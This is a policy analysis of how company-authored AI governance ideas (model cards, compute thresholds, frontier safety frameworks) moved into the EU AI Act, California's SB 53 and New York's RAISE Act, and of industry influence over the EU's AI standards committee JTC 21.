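If every proposal were independent, the study would need only about 63 proposals in each group. This assumes that scores have a standard deviation of about one point and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63.

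Proposals from the same company are likely to resemble each other. If the 63 company proposals came from six developers, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two from the same developer, they would provide only about as much information as 11 independent proposals. There may be too few frontier developers for a precise answer about them, although a study that included smaller AI firms could be more precise.

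Even a clear difference would not show that employers had caused it. A company might hire people who already agreed with it, or publish only the proposals it liked. Following researchers as they join and leave companies would help with the first problem, since their earlier proposals would show what they thought before the company hired them. But few people have written detailed proposals both before and after such a move, and those who have may have changed their minds because the technology changed.

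## Three company ideas followed into legislation

No study has measured how strict company proposals are, so the next best evidence comes from tracing individual ideas into law. Statutes have no footnotes, so borrowing is documented only where an official text names the source. Where only a phrase or number matches, borrowing is at best likely. This section follows model cards, the compute threshold and the frontier safety framework because company staff helped write early versions of all three. In several places, those versions recommended more than American statutes now require.

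### Model cards

A model card is a public document that describes what an AI model is for and how well it works. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page card with every model they release. Eight of the nine researchers listed Google email addresses, and the ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, listed a University of Toronto address. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019.

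The model card has nine sections, running from basic details and intended use through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. The most demanding recommendation is that developers report results separately for groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type, and for combinations such as older women, because an average can hide poor results for one group. Suppose a smile detector correctly classifies 97% of 900 photographs of younger people and 70% of 100 photographs of older people. Its overall accuracy is 94.3%, and a buyer who saw only that figure would not know that it gets three in ten older faces wrong.

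Google's version of this demand adapted a rule that already applied to drug companies. Mitchell and colleagues point out that in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required clinical trial results to show differences by age, race and gender.

Mitchell and colleagues listed policymakers among the readers of a model card and wanted the card to name the developer, partly so that readers could infer possible conflicts of interest. But they made allowances for employers like their own. They wrote that the section on model details was not "a requirement to compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques", and they accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data.

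Developers adopted model cards long before any law mentioned them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards and found that having one moderately increased a model's downloads, so developers had a commercial reason to write them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, offered a tool for writing them.

The EU's AI Act mentions model cards by name only in recital 89, part of the introductory text that explains the law without imposing duties. The recital encourages developers of free and open-source AI components to follow "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets". This wording shows that the drafters borrowed the idea, though the recital expressly excludes general-purpose models.

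The binding duty for general-purpose models is in Article 53, which does not use the term "model card". The information required by Annex XI overlaps a good deal with what a model card contains, so model cards probably had some influence. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) had already based a reporting format on them and matched it to the draft Act. But anyone listing facts about a piece of software would probably include its purpose and release date, even without Google's paper.

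California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model. In the copy kept by AGORA, a developer complies if it publishes the information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". System cards are the longer reports that frontier developers now publish about a model's tests and safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains that developers already made such disclosures in model cards, but that the cards varied so much in detail that some models could look safer than others without being so. This is also documented borrowing, although California took the idea from industry practice and not directly from the 2018 paper.

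| The 2018 model card | AI Act, general-purpose models | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Model date | Release date and means of distribution | Release date |
| Intended uses and users | Tasks the model is meant to perform | Intended uses |
| Uses outside its scope | Acceptable use policies | General restrictions or conditions on use |
| Where to send questions or comments | Not listed | A way for people to contact the developer |
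| Training data, where possible | Type, origin and selection of the data | Not listed |
| Test results by group and combination of groups | Test results, with no breakdown by group | Large developers only: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |

The AI Act requires more than SB 53 but makes less of it public. A provider must keep the documentation ready for the EU's AI Office and national authorities and give part of it to companies that build on the model. The only thing Article 53 requires it to publish is a summary of the training data. In California, developers must publish everything in the table's last column on their websites, but a developer with revenue of $500 million or less has so little to publish that it could fit on a single page.

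Neither law requires results by group for general-purpose models. The AI Act comes closest in Article 13, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and requires information "when appropriate" about performance on specific groups of people. Company pressure may not be the reason for the gap in SB 53, because that law is about catastrophes and the card was largely about discrimination. On this point, Google's employees proposed more than California later required of Google, which is some evidence against the view that company authors weaken rules. However, a voluntary proposal puts little burden on an employer, who can ignore it.

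### "Frontier AI Regulation"

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) proposed separate rules for the most capable AI models. Eight of its 24 authors listed an AI company or its laboratory as their affiliation: four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab. A ninth, Yonadav Shavit, listed Harvard but did the work as a contractor for OpenAI, according to a note. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks. Three of the six lead authors were company staff.

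According to a notice on the first page, being listed as an author "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper" by the author or their organisation. The paper is therefore not a statement of OpenAI's position. Because of the notice, readers also cannot tell whether a company employee wrote or agreed with any given passage.

The argument starts from three difficulties. A model can develop dangerous capabilities that nobody predicted, its safeguards can fail once people are using it, and copies can spread through theft or open release. Rules that apply only to particular uses, such as medicine or policing, would come too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed three building blocks:

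- a process for setting safety standards, with academics, ethicists and consumer representatives taking part
- registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what developers are doing
- ways to make developers comply, from voluntary certification to fines and licences

Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's permission to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps to train one. The paper reserves licensing for the riskiest activities and says that requiring it for the systems of 2023 could be excessive. It also suggests subsidies for smaller organisations.

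Licensing would worry a critic of exclusion most, and Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that licences could centralise power in the companies that held them. They also warned that rules based on private-sector expertise could favour industry "to the detriment of society". Their remedies included detailed input from academia and civil society, and a waiting period before former regulators could work for companies they had regulated. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a licence, but both include reporting, the less burdensome proposal.

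### From an example to a legal threshold

The paper defines frontier models as highly capable models that "could possess dangerous capabilities". A regulator would struggle to apply that definition, because nobody knows what a model can do before it is trained. An appendix therefore discusses a simpler threshold based on training computation, "for example" 10²⁶ operations. Developers can work out in advance whether they will cross it, and anyone who can pay for that much computing can probably afford to comply. According to the estimates the paper cites, no model trained by then had reached it.

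The appendix makes no firm recommendation and describes two flaws in the threshold. As methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so dangerous models will eventually appear below the threshold. Someone could also download an open model from just below the threshold and train it further. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by formula as models improve, and setting some minimal rules on open release for models that used a tenth or a hundredth as many operations as the threshold.

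Three months later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the government on models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The order gives no source for that number, but its wording closely resembles the paper's. The paper lists "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" as a dangerous capability, and the order lists "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Both lists also include helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. The order's drafters very likely borrowed from the paper, although both texts could have drawn on an earlier one.

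The Commerce Department was supposed to replace the order's temporary threshold with a technical definition. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted in *From Principles to Rules* that the order's reporting duties applied to systems "more advanced than any that exist today". The companies expected to cross the threshold, and a rule for future models has to start above present ones. Both points weaken the possible criticism that the companies had helped to suggest a threshold that left out all their existing products.

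President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 repeats its compute threshold word for word, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". The Assembly committee says SB 53 drew inspiration from the AI Act, the California working group's report and SB 1047, which also used 10²⁶. The threshold's path from the order to SB 53 is therefore well documented, but the paper's influence on the order is only likely.

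SB 53 describes a foundation model as trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This part of the definition comes from Stanford researchers, who defined the term in much the same way in 2021. Anderljung and colleagues quoted the Stanford definition.

The AI Act uses a different term, "systemic risk", which it presumes a general-purpose model poses if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act's resemblance to the paper is too general to show that its drafters borrowed from it. A group of influential scholars in China has also advocated compute thresholds, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

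| Text | Threshold | What follows above it | Provision for models below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Frontier AI Regulation", July 2023 | 10²⁶, as an example | Possible regulation | A threshold that falls over time; rules on open release near the line |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | 10²³ for biological models; Commerce could change the definition |
| AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of business users |
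| SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, plus a safety framework for large developers | Yearly advice to the Legislature on updating the definition |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended 2026 | 10²⁶ | Much the same as SB 53 | A state office can recommend changes |

### What models below the line do to the rule

The best-known critic of these thresholds was also one of the paper's 24 authors. Sara Hooker, then at Cohere, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024. In passages that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker also had a conflict of interest, but it is hard to say which position it favored, because a small developer gains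 from a high threshold that exempts it and Hooker was attacking such thresholds.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several ways to get a dangerous model without crossing the training-compute threshold. A developer can let a finished model use more computing power on each answer, which makes it more capable without adding to the training total. It can also distil a large model into a small one. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its total, but an addition that small will rarely push a model over the threshold.

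Over time, better methods weaken a compute threshold the most. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's level every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. The rule would then miss an efficient developer while still covering a wasteful one whose model was equally dangerous.

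SB 53 makes this worse because its main duties apply model by model. An earlier version of the bill also covered some foundation models below the threshold, but legislators removed that provision. If a large developer trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then, using better methods, a more capable one with 6 × 10²⁵, it must publish a transparency report only for the first, although the second poses the greater risk. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that this case is already common.

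A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators might not have the staff to oversee them all, and some would be far behind the frontier by then. A threshold can have both problems at once, covering large, outdated models while missing smaller, more capable ones.

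Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call thresholds "one tool among many" and would combine them with other measures, such as capability tests or user counts. On this view, compute is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine. The argument works for the AI Act, because the Commission can add a model that the filter missed, but less well for SB 53, which gives no official that power.

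An earlier version of California's bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology advises the Legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and any change needs a new statute. New York's first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such clause.

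In 2023, company authors had openly described the weakness that Hooker attacked, along with a possible remedy. The American statutes adopted the company authors' number but left out the formula for lowering it.

### Company safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be, set safeguards for each level and committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place. ARC Evals, now METR, was promoting the same kind of policy that month, so the idea did not come only from companies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. It rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed OpenAI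 to release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards were applied.

Governments adopted the idea almost immediately. In October 2023 the British government listed nine safety practices for frontier developers, with "responsible capability scaling" first. Schuett and colleagues later used the same nine practices to work out how detailed regulation should be. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks, though they faced no penalty for breaking the promise. They would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

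The EU's code of practice, finished in July 2025, asks signatories for a "Safety and Security Framework" with much the same structure. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) checked how much of the code companies were already following. They searched the published policies and model cards of more than a dozen companies for passages similar to each safety measure in the code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

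This is good evidence that the code broadly followed industry practice, but weaker evidence about any single clause, because a relevant passage may commit a company to less than the measure requires, and a company might not follow its policy. The comparison also predates the final text.

The code added commitments that companies had not made at Seoul. Signatories must send the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. They must also assess harmful manipulation, a risk close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed from its framework three months earlier. They need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

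In California the legislature itself documents the borrowing. A finding in SB 53 says that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them report consistently enough. The law then lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address:

- national and international standards and industry best practices
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
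- measures to reduce the risks
- review of those measures before deployment or extensive internal use
- assessment by third parties
- updates to the framework
- security of the model's weights
- response to safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

The last of these has some force because large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments, every three months by default.

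At Seoul the companies promised to set thresholds and stay below them. SB 53 instead requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" its thresholds, and does not bar developers from releasing a model that exceeds them. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and has developers explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Another of the committee's analyses, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, describes a draft with yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they approach using third parties.

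New York started with a stricter text. As first passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and it let state officials see the safety protocol with almost no redactions. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

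Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's text replaced much of the original. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, writes that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, and quotes the announcement that the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework". The amendment, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, copies California's ten subjects and its clause on model cards almost word for word.

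The amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the original 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also strengthened California's wording by requiring a New York framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, rather than only how the developer "approaches" it.

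| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Do not develop or deploy the model | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework |
| Outside evaluators | At the company's discretion | Required in most cases | Describe any use of them | Describe any use of them in detail |
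| Who sees the framework | The public, with exceptions for sensitive information | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, if needed | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Highest penalty | None | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York, like California, can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but whether it can be fined depends on what it chose to write. Suppose one developer's framework says it will withhold any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and another's says it will "consider additional safeguards" for such a model. Both find that their model has this capability, consider additional safeguards, and release it anyway. The first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't. Developers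 therefore have a reason to amend their frameworks to make vaguer promises.

A regulator with the power to reject a vague framework could prevent this. Schuett and colleagues, who call "Frontier AI Regulation" their most relevant source, recommended that governments begin with broad principles and let developers work out the details, since developers know most about safety practices. They made this conditional on regulators and third parties closely overseeing compliance, because they also assumed that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. SB 53 leaves the details to developers but gives no agency the job of deciding whether a framework is good enough. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes a power to make rules and sets up an office, funded by the large developers, to carry out the act.

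## Who writes the technical standards

California leaves each developer to fill in the details of its own safety framework. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, the EU gives that task to JTC 21, a committee of experts, many of whom work for companies that sell AI. The AI Act requires the data behind such a system to be sufficiently representative, for example, but gives no figure. JTC 21 writes standards for how firms can meet such requirements. Its current task excludes general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT because the EU's code of practice covers them.

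### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product-safety laws have set out what a product must achieve and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has six main steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
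2. Working groups of experts draft the standard by consensus.
3. The draft goes out for a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and its own request.
6. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

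The standard has no legal effect until the last step, after which firms that follow it are presumed to conform with the law. The European Parliament or a national government can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission sent them its request for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and amended the request in 2025. The Commission reportedly left out ETSI because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

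The Commission wanted the standards finished in 2025, but it did not announce the first reference in the Official Journal until 19 October 2026. The reference was to EN 18286, a quality management standard, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

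The wording of a single clause can determine how much work a firm has to do. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A standard could require the company to document its steps for finding and reducing bias, or it could require the company to compare how often the software recommends equally qualified men and women and to fix any gap above three percentage points. If the software recommends 60% of the men and 45% of the women, the company could meet the first requirement without fixing the gap, but not the second. Companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, so an outsider might never learn of the gap.

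Standards bodies tend to write clauses of the first kind. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that these bodies focus on process more than outcomes, which can make an outcome harder to enforce. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards instead calls for reproducible tests, rules about the product rather than the company's competence or resources, and requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices. The first clause would probably meet none of these criteria.

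### Why the courts treat standards as law

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members sell the standards, but the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The case, *James Elliott Construction*, began as an Irish dispute over crushed stone that a builder had bought for a youth centre. A private body had written the standard for the stone, but it did so at the Commission's request, and the standard gained legal effects when the Official Journal published its reference. The court could therefore interpret the standard like other EU law. It also expected the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

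In *Public.Resource.Org*, decided in March 2024, two non-profit organisations wanted free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court overruled the Commission because the standards were part of EU law, so there was an overriding public interest in letting people read them.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that following a harmonised standard can, in practice, be the only way to show compliance. An engineer whose clause is included in a referenced standard has therefore written part of EU law, possibly a part that their own employer will have to follow. Neither ruling gave the public a right to know who wrote the clause.

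### Counting the committee

Since no official list of JTC 21's members and their employers was available, Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles, added people whom others described as members, and found a few more through conference pages and similar sources. This produced 143 names.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
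| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies account for 78 people, or 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. The largest groups came from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, with four current employees each. Amazon had two and Google at least one. The investigation names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may be because the standards concern high-risk systems and not their general-purpose models.

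The list is incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm that everyone who claimed membership online belonged to the committee. There is also an obvious reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw none: consultants can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while civil servants gain little from it. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the industry share would fall to 39% if none of the missing 57 came from companies or consultancies, and rise to 68% if all of them did.

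In its 2026 reply, the European Commission said it had no official statistics on whom the members represent. The membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply gives no response rate or separate figures for these groups, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

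That seems to contradict the campaigners' 55% and the Commission's earlier position. In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The committee may have changed in the meantime, or the two counts may have treated consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in the table had called themselves independents, 62% of the same 143 members would have counted as outside industry. Choosing between the two counts would require knowing who pays the consultants. They do not have to disclose this publicly, and at meetings members hear only a person's name and country.

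The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct adds to the secrecy. Under it, participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes commit not to reveal the identity or affiliation of other participants without their agreement. The European Commission reproduces the full sentence, but Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it without these conditions. Many organisations have a similar rule so that people can speak freely. But CEN and CENELEC also keep working documents from outsiders, and an anonymous member told Corporate Europe Observatory that the confidentiality rules were so broad that they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

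### Votes, drafts and line managers

The five large firms named above supplied at least 15 of the 143 people, or about a tenth. If these firms dominate JTC 21, as the campaigners claim, they must do so through something other than the number of people they supply.

The national bodies, which hold the votes, may write the standards. Each forms its position in a "mirror committee" at home. A multinational can join the mirror committee of every country where it has a branch, while a small German firm will probably join only the German one. An expert with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory about seeing people from seven countries offer very similar opinions, then realising that they had the same line manager.

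In the few countries that publish their committee members, companies were in the majority, with more than half of the members in France and Britain and 30 of the 52 in the Netherlands. Civil society had 4% of the seats in France and two of the 89 in Britain, which still takes part in European standards work. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation must present the position agreed at home, which limits Microsoft's power, but can still choose which questions to raise and how firmly to object.

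Drafting a standard may matter more than voting on it. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, says the work often starts with no draft and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the company will have less to change if the standard stays close to that policy.

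This would help a large firm even if the standard were strict. Suppose its internal policy requires 40 separate records for each high-risk system. If the committee adopts that list, the firm carries on as before, while a rival that keeps a different set of 40 must rebuild its paperwork without becoming any more careful. So the view that company authors raise their rivals' costs fits standards work rather well, though Shrishak's account is only one participant's description of how drafting works.

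Small firms have some influence. Small Business Standards, an association that represents them, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It is one of four organisations that the EU funds to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of every kind, including those for toys and building materials. They can join the debates but cannot vote. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, calls for stronger representation of small firms.

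### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

In one dispute, large companies wanted Europe to use an existing international standard. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also JTC 21's editor for the European standard. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the international text in Europe.

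ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act because it covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The Act also defines risk as a danger to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, while the ISO standard defines it as a risk to the organisation. The same expert feared that companies could use the ISO definition to weigh harm to people's rights against profit. A firm might, for example, accept the risk of software that rejects too many older applicants because fixing it would delay a profitable launch.

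JTC 21's experts agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the AI Act. EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, was the first standard for the Act to appear in the Official Journal.

The companies' preferred text therefore lost, even though a company employee was the editor. This counts against the idea that whoever drafts a standard gets their way, at least when officials review the draft against a law. But the dispute delayed work on the standard by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees, and one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, suspected that large companies caused such delays deliberately. Nobody has produced evidence of intent, and a company that sincerely wanted a single global standard would also have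 argued for ISO/IEC 42001.

The expert's account also suggests that the legal review mattered more than the mix of participants. The expert said nobody had challenged the definition of risk in the international committee until JTC 21 had to apply it to a regulation.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission replied in August that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

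European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. One concerned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She found that statement difficult to reconcile with the court rulings.

In its reply, the European Commission accepted "several key responsibilities" before, during and after the drafting, but said the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, where they could advise but not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. The European Commission (2025) had already told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was involved "much more than usual".

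The Commission also defended the companies' role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the result. It said the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would be unsuitable for standards work because they would exclude anyone who provides AI systems. This is the argument from knowledge again. The review of the drafts partly supports it, because the officials were finding faults in a text that specialists had written, which is easier than writing one.

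The weaker part of the defence concerned secrecy. The European Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes and agendas. It also argued that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. That may be right for a draft, which resembles a product the bodies will later sell, but it is much harder to see how a list of members' employers would reduce sales. In April 2026 Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss these issues. In her letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also require the release of minutes and lists of participants.

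Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of the standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho stressed that transparency is important for measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Two days later, her office repeated the request in the headline of a news item, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

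Both sides can cite the outcome. The Ombudsman found the Commission's conduct acceptable, but she could not rule on CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies outside her remit. The decision does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, and outsiders cannot check because they still have no official list of who works for whom. They can read the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates for JTC 21 and which had about 500 subscribers, but it does not replace the minutes.

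### Common specifications

The Commission could also write the technical rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act allows it to adopt "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, and a firm that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. Yeung and Shaw have proposed that the Commission do this work instead of leaving it to the standards bodies.

The main attraction is accountability, because citizens can ask the Commission for documents, complain about it to the Ombudsman and challenge its acts in court. Copyright in a standard would no longer be a reason to keep early drafts secret. A public authority would also decide how much bias is acceptable, which would answer the objection to a private committee making that decision. Better balance on JTC 21 would not. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has long taken part in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe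 Observatory that it has some advantages for technical details, but that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations".

The Commission would still have to get the knowledge from somewhere. If it asked the same engineers for advice, company authors would keep some of their influence, though officials would decide what to accept and could be made to explain why. Without that advice, it might write tests that nobody could carry out. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), also says that the copyright question remains open for common specifications, and that introducing more of them before the EU reforms its standards system could create fragmentation and uncertainty.

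In February 2026 the European Commission was concerned about JTC 21's delays but was not planning any common specifications for the AI Act. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were not good enough. Because the Commission may still replace a weak standard, JTC 21 has some reason to write a stronger one, but it has less reason if the Commission says it would rather not step in.

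In October the Commission proposed a new regulation for the whole standards system. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the reform. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can fall back on common specifications, strengthen the standards bodies' duty to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and add transparency requirements. It would let anyone read standards developed under EU law free of charge.

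The proposal would address several of the campaigners' complaints, depending on what its transparency requirements cover. Publishing finished standards, for example, would not show who had proposed a clause. The Commission also wants an expert centre to provide "strategic steering", according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet agreed to any of it.

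### Drafting outside the EU

JTC 21 takes much of its material from an international committee, ISO/IEC SC 42, where companies appear to have even more influence. In January 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven international standards relevant to JTC 21, and six of those editors represented companies. More than a third of the standards then in progress at JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts.

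International standards also contain fewer firm requirements. An expert active on both committees blamed lobbying by technology companies, which preferred recommendations because requirements cost money. Another possible explanation is that a worldwide standard has to suit countries with very different laws, and its drafters may settle for recommendations if they can't agree on requirements. Either way, a European committee that starts from such a text has to add the requirements itself.

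In the United States, government employees more often do the drafting. NIST staff wrote the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, after workshops and several rounds of public comment. Companies had plenty of opportunity to influence it, but NIST published the written comments it received, so readers can compare a company's requests with the final text. NIST has also started writing "zero drafts", early versions of AI standards that it prepares with public input and then hands to private standards bodies. A committee that starts from a public draft has less need of a company's internal policy.

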